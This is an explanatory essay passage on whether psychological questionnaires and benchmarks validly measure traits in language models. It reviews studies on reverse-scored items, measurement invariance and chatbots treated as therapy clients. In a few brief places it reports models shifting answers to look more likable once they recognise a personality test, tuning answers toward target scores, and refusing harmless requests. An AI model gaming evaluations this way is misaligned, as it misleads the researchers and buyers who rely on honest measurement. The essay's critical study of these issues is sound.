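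Very little of the network around test X carries over to a language model, because a model has no palm sweat to measure and no fraternity brothers to rate it. A researcher could look for substitutes, such as whether a threatening prompt makes the model reason worse. Until someone does that, a model's score on test X has none of the support that a student's score has.

Evidence that a test is valid can be weak for people too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Critics who reject an AI score for lack of validation should check whether the human scores meet the same standard.

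### Four kinds of evidence

One of the main kinds of evidence in such a network is what psychologists call convergent evidence. This is a correlation between the test and another measure of the same or a related construct, like the correlation of 0.68 between test X and the older anxiety questionnaire.

Discriminant evidence is the absence of a correlation where the theory predicts none. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity and, for the example, define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is $0.60^2 = 36\%$. That share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

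Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast a later outcome, as when the block-sorting test forecasts how well new employees work. Ecological evidence shows that scores match behaviour in everyday settings. For example, a model that rejects sexist statements on a questionnaire should write equally good reference letters for men and women.

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) notes that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they do on other tasks. Fodor expects a bigger problem with language models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, the higher score reflects a real gain, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. For AI, the equivalent check is whether training that raises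 a benchmark score also improves the work that the benchmark is meant to represent. In early 2025, Fodor found that few benchmarks came with evidence linking their scores to real tasks.

### Does the attribute exist, and does it cause the scores?

Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler and more demanding definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition does not involve correlations with other attributes. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute leads to the answer.

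The causal and network views often agree. Hu and colleagues imagined a robot that passes the mirror test because it raises its arm whenever it sees a red dot. Its pass is invalid on the causal view because self-recognition did not cause the movement, and on the network view because the robot would not do other things that self-recognition predicts, such as pick itself out in a photograph.

Cronbach and Meehl's view and Borsboom and colleagues' definition can disagree when test scores correlate with the expected behaviour but the trait being tested doesn't cause the scores. Suppose a developer makes a series of chatbots more and more outgoing, using one set of training examples for conversations and another for personality questionnaires. The versions with higher extraversion scores will also start more conversations, which on Cronbach and Meehl's view supports the questionnaire's validity.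 On Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the questionnaire is not valid for these chatbots, because whatever makes them chatty has no effect on how they answer the items. The developer could discover this by removing one set of examples and finding that only one of the two behaviours changes.

A test can also look valid on the causal view but not on the network view. Human mental abilities tend to correlate, so psychologists expect someone with an exceptional memory for digits to do reasonably well on other mental tests. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested repeated 50 digits almost perfectly but sorted cards badly. On the network view, this counts against treating the digit score as a measure of working memory in the human sense. On the causal view, repeating digits could still be a valid test of a model's short-term storage, if that storage exists and determines the score.

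AI researchers are unusually well placed to study causes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that a researcher can change the order of the answers and run the same model again, or fix what different models learn before a test. Researchers can't do this as cleanly with people. The causal view also requires that the model have the attribute, which is much harder to show.

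### Predictions that could easily fail

A correct prediction is weak evidence if it would probably have come true anyway. Meehl later argued that researchers should put their theories in "grave danger" of refutation. Sühr and colleagues apply this to a common type of study. In these studies, a researcher gives a chatbot a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, finds that its average scores do not differ significantly from people's, and concludes that its personality is human-like.

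This result is very easy to get. Personality questionnaires usually include some items that point the other way, such as "I am quiet around strangers" on an extraversion scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher reverses the answers to these items, so that an answer $a$ counts as $6 - a$. If a share $r$ of the items is reversed and the chatbot gives the same answer every time, its average is

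$$(1-r)\,a + r\,(6-a).$$

If a model gives the same answer to every item on a five-point scale and half the items are reverse-scored, its average is exactly 3. If 40% are reverse-scored and the answer is always 4, the average is 3.2. In a human reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a program that always answers 4 would look human by this measure. They report that some instruction-tuned models answer in roughly this way.

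A score far from the human average would not have refuted the claim either, because the researcher could have said that the chatbot had a different personality. A riskier prediction would be that a chatbot which agrees with "I start conversations with strangers" will disagree with "I am quiet around strangers". A program that always gives the same answer fails that test. Predicting how the chatbot will behave in actual conversations would be riskier still.

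Sühr and colleagues compare such studies to early work on saliency maps, images meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a neural network relied on. The maps looked convincing until researchers got similar ones from networks with random weights. A personality study could run a similar check by scoring a program that answers at random. If that program also comes out as human-like, the chatbot's result is very weak evidence about personality.

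### A benchmark that agrees with other benchmarks

Sühr and colleagues use an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, to show how convergent evidence can mislead. Its multiple-choice questions are hard even for human experts. Its makers claim that it measures general intelligence in language models because models that score high on it also score high on other intelligence benchmarks. But if those benchmarks don't measure intelligence, agreement with them is a bad sign. All of these benchmarks, including IntelliBench, may instead track a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

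Suppose IntelliBench and an older benchmark each correlate at 0.9 with training compute and have nothing else in common. By the rule for loadings given earlier, they will correlate with each other at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which looks like excellent convergent evidence. The makers can check for this by calculating the correlation that remains when compute is held constant:

$$r_{12\cdot c} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1c}\,r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}.$$

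Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and $r_{1c}$ and $r_{2c}$ are their correlations with compute. In this example the result is zero. If the correlation between the benchmarks were 0.90 instead, the result would be $0.09/0.19 \approx 0.47$, so the benchmarks would share something beyond compute.

Even a result of zero would not prove that IntelliBench fails to measure intelligence. More compute may make models more intelligent, much as schooling improves children's reasoning. If so, holding compute constant would remove part of what the makers want to measure. But we would then learn nothing from the agreement between benchmarks that we couldn't learn from the training budget. A more informative prediction is that, among models with equal compute, those with higher IntelliBench scores will also do better at unfamiliar tasks.

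A benchmark's makers could define machine intelligence as training compute, but Sühr and colleagues think this would mislead people, who already have clear expectations of the word "intelligence". They argue that an intelligence benchmark must correlate strongly with indicators of human intelligence, and that agreement with similarly named benchmarks is not enough.

Choosing questions that are hard for experts also assumes that people and models find questions hard for the same reasons, which may not be true. Fodor gives an example from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest, while language models scored about the same on the easier and hardest questions. This suggests that the models of the time answered the questions differently from people, but it does not show that they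 lacked the knowledge to answer them.

### Comparing questionnaire answers with behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) looked for several kinds of evidence at once. They gave three established questionnaires to 17 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 items on attitudes to women, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight on attitudes to Black people, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 on how much a person values care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity.

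They began with reliability, measured as the share of answers that stayed the same after a small change to the test. Averaging their results over the 17 models gives these figures:

| Change to the test | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded with the same meaning | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Prompt ends in a question mark, not a colon | 92% | 89% | 88% |

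People also change some answers when the wording changes. Jung and colleagues gave both wordings to 144 people in the United States and found that most models were about as consistent as the people. Reversing the order of the options should hardly affect a person's answers, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism inventory, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism scale. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept none of its answers on the racism scale when the options were reversed and all of them when only the punctuation changed. A program that chose options purely by their position would produce the same pattern. Jung and colleagues describe the overall reliability as moderate.

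The convergent correlations were in the expected direction. As in people, racism and sexism scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view of women as pure and in need of men's protection, and concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. In an earlier draft, the three figures were 0.53, 0.43 and −0.28. These correlations are fairly weak support for the tests' validity. Even if the 17 models were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.48, positive or negative, one time in twenty, and many of the models belong to the same families. Training a model to reject offensive statements could also lower its sexism and racism scores together, regardless of how the model behaves elsewhere.

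For ecological evidence, Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with an everyday task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "leader" for men and "warm" for women. A score of 1 means no difference between the letters, and higher scores mean more stereotyping.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in saying that they were white or Black. The score is the gap in an index of seven measures, including income, rent and unemployment. A positive score means that white users got the better-off neighbourhoods.
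- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to keep quiet about an event because the boss wants it kept from colleagues. GPT-4o judged which side the advice took and agreed with human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

One model could not follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16. All of them scored above 1 for stereotyping, from 1.42 to 1.75, and the housing gap ranged from 0.01 to 3.21. For sexism and racism, the questionnaire and behaviour had weak to strong negative correlations, so models that looked better on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

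The clearest pattern was in housing. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the gap was 0.01, 1.43, 2.56 and 2.37. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21, the last of which is almost half a standard deviation on each of the seven measures. Larger models also tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Size may explain both trends. A very small model may lack information about which neighbourhoods are well off, so it cannot steer anyone towards them, while a larger one has that information and may also have learned to reject openly racist statements. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that blunt questionnaire items can trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

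Cronbach and Meehl warned that the behaviour used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself, and this applies to the reference letters. One of the lists of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". English uses "her" where it uses either "him" or "his" for a man, so the list picks up more words in a woman's letter even if the two letters are otherwise identical. Take a 400-word letter for a man with 10 uses of "him", 15 of "his" and 10 other words from the list. The same letter for a woman contains 35 listed words instead of 20. The stereotyping score for this list would be

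$$\frac{35/365}{20/380} \approx 1.82,$$

and the average over all five lists would be 1.16 without any stereotyping. The whole range across models is only 0.33, so differences in how often they use pronouns could change the ranking. The morality result has another weakness. The models sided with authority in 23% to 34% of the relevant dilemmas, so there was little difference in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

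The housing result is stronger, because the prompts differed only in the user's race and the gaps were large. A landlord or city office that plans to use a model for housing advice therefore has good reason to test it on that task first, however well it does on the racism scale. The figures apply only to these models, none of which is a leading system in late 2026.

### When a ranking is enough

One defence of benchmarks is that they don't need construct validity, because they are meant to show which model is better. Sühr and colleagues attribute this defence to the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt. In Hardt's account, machine learning advanced because researchers could use any method that improved the score on a shared test. The resulting rankings often hold up on new data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.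 The accuracy of individual models changed considerably on the new images, but their order stayed the same.

Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for models that learned from the same data and face related tasks. An engineer who has trained two versions of an image classifier on the same photographs can use a benchmark to choose between them without a theory of vision. The defence does not cover the exact score, which can change with a new set of questions. It also does not cover comparisons with people, because people and models have not learned from the same data, and a model that does better than people on one task may do worse than them on another.

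Rankings of language models from different companies are also less reliable, since each company trains on its own data. Even the mix of questions can decide the order. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. If a model scores 5 percentage points higher than its rival on law and 20 points lower on chemistry, it answers about 88 more law questions correctly and about 61 fewer chemistry questions, so it ranks higher on the two subjects combined. This doesn't show that the model is more intelligent, though the ranking may be useful to a law firm.

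A ranking named after a trait also needs construct validity. Jung and colleagues compared how the models ranked on each questionnaire with how they ranked in behaviour, so their results are direct evidence against the claim that a model with a lower racism score is less racist than its rivals.

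## Does a questionnaire measure the same thing in people and in AI?

Jung and colleagues compared AI models with one another, but many claims about AI personality compare a model with people, such as the claim that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average adult. Such a comparison needs measurement invariance, which means that a person and a chatbot with the same level of agreeableness get the same score, apart from chance differences.

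### When equal traits give unequal scores

With simpler letters than before, the measurement model for item $i$ is

$$X_i = a_i + l_i T + e_i.$$

The answer $X_i$ starts from an intercept $a_i$, rises with the trait level $T$ at a rate set by the loading $l_i$, and also depends on everything else, $e_i$. Sühr and colleagues use the definition of invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993,

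$$F(X \mid T, \text{group}) = F(X \mid T),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers. Once a researcher knows the trait level, learning whether the test-taker is a person or a chatbot should not change which answers to expect.

Researchers also use weaker versions. If only the loadings are equal, a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in score in both groups. Comparing the groups' average scores requires equal intercepts as well. Strict invariance also requires $e_i$ to have the same variance in both groups.

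Suppose each of the ten items on the extraversion questionnaire has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 for people, with $T$ measured in standard deviations from the average adult. An average adult then scores 30, as in the norms given earlier. The table adds two imaginary groups of chatbots, one with intercepts of 3.4 and one with loadings of 0.2.

| Trait level $T$ | People | Chatbots, higher intercepts | Chatbots, lower loadings |
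|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 29 | 28 |
| 0 | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 34 |

With higher intercepts, a chatbot as extraverted as the average adult scores 34, about the 75th percentile of adults. A researcher could still compare these chatbots with each other, because each standard deviation of extraversion adds five points, as it does for people. With lower loadings, the average chatbot gets the right score, but a very extraverted one scores the same as a person only 0.8 standard deviations above average. Subtracting a constant would correct the error from higher intercepts but not the error from lower loadings, which varies with the trait level.

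To estimate intercepts and loadings, researchers need many test-takers who differ in the trait. For language models, the test-takers can be many models, one model given many personas, or one model run many times. Sühr and colleagues note that the field has not settled which of these is right.

Researchers ran GPT-4 100 times on a 60-item questionnaire for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One item is about whether the test-taker is inventive. Its loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so openness accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to that item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

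This evidence is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random differences between runs of one model. If one person took the test 100 times, small day-to-day changes in their answers need not follow the pattern of differences between people either. Studies that use personas or many models are more informative.

### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

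In an early study of this kind, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first checked whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 agreed with both an item and its reverse, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They flipped the answers to reversed items, then subtracted the average score on those items from the average on the others. A consistent test-taker gets about 0, and a program that always strongly agrees gets $5 - 1 = 4$.

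More than a million people who took the test online averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which is very unusual for a person. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but well within the human range.

They then gave each model 100 personas and looked for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the 60 items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. None of the three models produced that pattern, with or without personas. The comparison slightly favors people, because the questionnaire's makers had dropped items that didn't fit the five groups in human answers. Still, a researcher who scores a model on five separate traits assumes a structure that these models' answers did not have.

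Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned the check on reversed items into a way of measuring how much of the difference between models comes from the trait. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the answer scale, $T$ the trait level in the scale's own units, and $b$ a tendency to choose high numbers whatever the item asks. The expected average answers are

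$$\text{ordinary items: } T + b, \qquad \text{reversed items: } 2m - T + b.$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, an extravert with $T = 4$ and no bias averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones. A program that always answers 4 averages 4 on both, which gives $T = 3$ and $b = 1$. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across test-takers is

$$\operatorname{Var}(b) - \operatorname{Var}(T).$$

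A negative correlation between ordinary and reversed items therefore means that test-takers differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues found that the correlation had opposite signs in people and models for every trait.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
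| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

If both averages vary equally, the share of variation due to bias is $(1 + r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation. A correlation of +0.81 gives about 90%, and −0.82 gives 9%. Meyer and colleagues calculated that bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowered the correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74.

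With bias this large, a researcher can change a model's measured personality by choosing which items to include. The program that always answers 4 would score 4 for extraversion on a questionnaire with no reversed items and 2 on one with only reversed items. Meyer and colleagues found that real models' profiles also shifted with the choice of items.

The result applies less clearly to the strongest systems. Of the 56 models, 46 were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and the size of their typical bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness matched the human median. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about differences between them. The analysis also concerns only what makes models differ. If all 56 had the trait of agreeableness to the same degree, it would explain none of the variation between them.

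Balanced items also can't remove a preference for flattering answers. An agreeable test-taker and one that merely gives the approved answer both disagree with "I am rude to people". Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports an experiment that varied how many personality questions a model received at once. When GPT-4 received five or more, enough to make it clear that this was a personality test, its scores on well-liked traits rose by more than one standard deviation and its neuroticism score fell by a similar amount. In the measurement model, the number of questions in the prompt shifted the intercepts.

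Another problem is that models have already seen well-known questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that they had memorised items from popular inventories and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. People can also fake a personality test, as job applicants sometimes do, so the ability to adjust answers doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

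Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*, the largest of these studies. They first checked whether the items suit what the test is supposed to measure (content validity). Items written for people did not pass. A question about enjoying parties, for example, has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. Items adapted for language models could pass.

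Improving the items did not fix the test's problems. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so ranking models by personality would depend on very small differences. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. A general tendency to give socially approved answers could explain this, and Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had more socially desirable scores than their base versions.

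### Consistent answers can fit badly

Defenders of personality tests for AI often point to internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items on a common scale with an average correlation of $\bar r$, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

Researchers often treat an alpha above about 0.8 as good, but a high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. For example, a questionnaire might have ten items for each of two unrelated traits. If items for the same trait correlate at 0.6 and items for different traits at 0, the average correlation over all 190 pairs is 0.28, and alpha is 0.89. A researcher who looked only at alpha would conclude that the 20 items form a good scale.

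Researchers can expose the problem by testing how well the measurement model reproduces the whole pattern of correlations. One common measure is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one that assumes the items are unrelated. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers yielded five factors with high internal consistency (an alpha of at least 0.93 for each) but poor fit (a comparative fit index of 0.65, or 0.53 under a stricter statistical model). Contreras points out that broad personality scales often fit poorly in people too, and relies instead on the fact that both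 halves of the data produced nearly the same factors. This is reasonable evidence that the factors are stable patterns in the answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers describe the models, which Contreras also tested.

### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

For this test, Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the same 25 models to ordinary requests. 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Three language models rated the full set, except that none rated models from its own developer. The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about traits such as how cautious or talkative each model was, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' own questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

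Caution is the clearest example because people rated it most reliably. Their ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.62} \approx 0.79$. The actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's own answers made it slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. The human ratings were less reliable here, which limited the correlation to about 0.56 at most, so 0.40 is fairly good. With only 25 models, however, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The questionnaire also hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote.

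The questionnaire would have looked more valid on one factor, responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with a request), if all the judges had been AI. It correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges and at 0.18 with people, possibly because the AI judges share the models' picture of a good assistant. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it only just reached statistical significance in a single test.

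In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a NeurIPS paper, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that personality questionnaires are an unfair test of models. Even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The researchers therefore also used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions to do a particular thing predict whether they do it. A Big Five item might ask whether the test-taker is generally cautious, whereas a planned-behaviour item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

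The study tested 11 models on four tasks. In the risk-taking task, the model played the card game, and in the sycophancy task, it faced pressure to conform to other people's opinions. The honesty task compared the model's stated confidence at two stages, and the implicit bias task measured how readily it matched groups with stereotypes. The table gives the correlation between stated intentions or attitudes and behaviour, followed by how consistent the behaviour was between the two conditions.

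| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a single conversation, the average over the first three tasks was 0.40, within the 0.25 to 0.50 range that researchers find for people's intentions. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average to 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues report both figures, and they had a reason to treat that task differently, because people's intentions have little control over their implicit associations. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. Of 88 correlations, three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

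"Human-level" could mislead here, because each correlation comes from about 54 runs of the same model with different temperatures, random seeds and standing instructions, while the human figures compare different people. A correlation of 0.40 therefore shows that a model's answers and behaviour tend to change together when its settings change, but not that a buyer could use a questionnaire to find out which of two models is more honest, which is closer to what Contreras tested.

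The sycophancy result also suggests why a shared conversation helps. A model's statement about resisting pressure becomes part of the prompt for the next task and can work like an instruction. In separate conversations, the models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

According to Kocielnik and colleagues, giving the models personas made their questionnaire answers more varied and more stable from one conversation to the next, but did not make their behaviour match those answers. If a company tells its chatbot to be cautious and then checks with a questionnaire, the chatbot may score as cautious but still take risks. Watching it make decisions would be a better check.

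### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

Sühr and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as an amount of a human trait. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A psychological test produces meaningful scores because its makers fitted a measurement model to answers from a particular group of people.
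2. The scores keep that meaning in another group only if the trait exists there and the same measurement model holds.
3. Language models do not belong to the original group. Human traits also summarise the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives, so nobody can assume that either condition carries over.
4. Researchers have not shown that the conditions hold for language models, and studies that checked have found clear violations.
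5. Anyone who reads a model's score as a human trait is therefore mistaken about what the number measures.

They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died.

The first two steps are standard in psychology, and the third is hard to dispute. The fourth has good support for personality questionnaires from Meyer and colleagues and from Zierahn and colleagues, but each kind of test needs its own check. The last step is the problem, because premises about missing evidence can show that a claim is unsupported, but not that it is false. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. The robot arm example makes the conclusion feel stronger because we already know that a robot arm has no heart, but we have no comparable knowledge about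 personality in a language model.

One way to close the gap is to define personality and check whether models have it. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compare models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and find that none is fully met. This supports the stronger conclusion, but only for readers who accept that definition.

The argument also does not rule out a modest use of the tests. If the monitor on the robot arm picked up vibrations from the motor, a mechanic might find the number useful without calling it a pulse. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) similarly treats questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond under standard prompts.

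Such tendencies can be fairly stable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions that reflect different cultural values. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same. Researchers could use that ranking to compare models on similar choices. The scores would not show how a model compares with people, however, and the paper cites earlier work in which stated values correlated with behaviour at less than 0.3.

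**Evidence for validity.** Some researchers claim to have supplied the missing evidence. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. They gave models short descriptions of characters with psychological traits of different strengths. In large instruction-tuned models, a strong description of a trait raised the matching score 98–100% of the time, and an opposite description lowered it 95–97% of the time. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, as it is in people. They conclude that the inventory validly assesses personality traits in language models.

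Their results support the narrower claim that the inventory could be a good measure of how well a model plays a character, which is what most of *MindShift* is about. One description of a depressed character includes a negative view of the character's own prospects and abilities. A model that answers the depression items accordingly has understood the description and kept to the role, as an actor could. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires the measured attribute to exist and to cause the scores, and here that attribute is the character in the prompt. The scores need not reveal any trait of the model itself.

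Vasiliuk and colleagues also stopped using human norms, because models' average scores were so different from people's. They converted each raw score $x$ with

$$50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for a population of models and personas. Suppose the average raw score on an anxiety scale is 12 for this population, and people average 6 with a standard deviation of 4. A model with 12 points would get a perfectly ordinary 50, while a person with the same answers would get 65. New norms make sense for comparing models with each other, but they give up the comparison with people that invariance is meant to justify.

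Invariance is necessary for comparing a model with people, but even an exact match to the human pattern would not prove that the model has the trait being measured. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales and exaggerated them. The models had evidently learned how people's answers are related. Such a model could pass a test of invariance when it plays many different people, without having any of their traits.

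**Differences between cultures.** A defender of the tests can object that human surveys often fail strict invariance too. Words change meaning in translation, and people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people in others. Psychologists respond by adapting the items, dropping the worst ones, or making only the comparisons that the remaining items allow. They don't conclude that people in one of the countries have no personality. If failing strict invariance were enough for an ontological error, much of cross-cultural psychology would contain the same error.

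This is a good objection to any argument that rests on strict invariance alone. But the failures in language models are often more basic. Cross-cultural studies tend to find that intercepts differ while loadings stay fairly similar, so the items still reflect the same trait. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the correlation between ordinary and reversed items had the opposite sign in models from the one in people. Psychologists also have other evidence of personality in every culture, such as behaviour and descriptions by friends. Contreras looked for such evidence in language models and mostly did not find it. The cultural comparison shows that researchers may be able to repair a failed test, but they have to do so before comparing scores.

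### Chatbots as therapy clients

Clinical questionnaires are a harder case, because a chatbot can produce both alarming scores and a detailed story to explain them. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The researchers asked the chatbots standard therapy questions about early years, relationships and fears, and reassured them as a supportive therapist would. They then gave the chatbots more than twenty questionnaires on anxiety, depression, shame and other conditions. They also tried Claude, which repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings or inner experience to report.

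The other three produced accounts that described their training as a life story, with learning from internet text as a chaotic childhood, training with human feedback as a strict upbringing, and safety testing as a betrayal. Gemini's account included the phrase "algorithmic scar tissue". The prompts had not suggested these comparisons. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored the maximum of 72 on a scale of trauma-related shame in one condition, and 80 out of 80 on a worry questionnaire in another.

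The format of the questionnaires made a large difference to the scores. On the worry questionnaire, one version of ChatGPT scored 80, the maximum, when it received the items one at a time, and 16, the minimum, when it received them all at once. ChatGPT and Grok often named the questionnaire when they received it whole, and then gave mostly healthy answers. Gemini often named it too, but its scores stayed high.

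Khadangi and colleagues followed this with 525 controlled sessions, described in the July 2026 version. In 100 of these sessions, they varied only the therapist's manner before giving the chatbots the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

| Therapist's manner | Average score | Moderate or severe by human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
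| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The chatbots identified the questionnaire in every session, so recognising it can't explain the difference. The therapist is also unlikely to have changed a real level of anxiety this much, because Khadangi and colleagues had reworded questions about the past week to ask about recent interactions with users, and a friendly interviewer should not greatly change the true answers to those. In the measurement model, the therapist's manner moved the intercepts across more than half the scale. Even if a chatbot had a fixed level of anxiety, nobody could work it out from these scores.

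Role-play explains the scores well. The training data contain therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and self-help worksheets, so a chatbot prompted to play a client is likely to answer as a client would, and a supportive therapist invites confessions. When the interviewer is neutral, the chatbot answers as a computer program and reports no symptoms.

Khadangi and colleagues accept part of this explanation but think it is incomplete. They propose that the chatbots have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation, constraint and worth, and that the therapist's manner determines only whether they do so in emotional or technical language. They counted these themes in the answers and found little overall change when they asked each question in a new conversation. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist, and persisted after the researcher told the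 chatbot that its story was wrong. Khadangi and colleagues state that they are not claiming the chatbots suffer or have a disorder.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a chatbot talks itself into a distressed character over a long conversation. They are much weaker evidence against role-play. Several of the themes are true of chatbots, which are trained and have limits on what they may say, so a chatbot reviewing its own performance has good reason to mention both. When Khadangi and colleagues told the chatbots to write about "the model" in unemotional language, mentions of training remained in 60% of answers, but shame disappeared from all 175. What remained was mostly accurate description, and the resemblance to a disorder depended on the scene.

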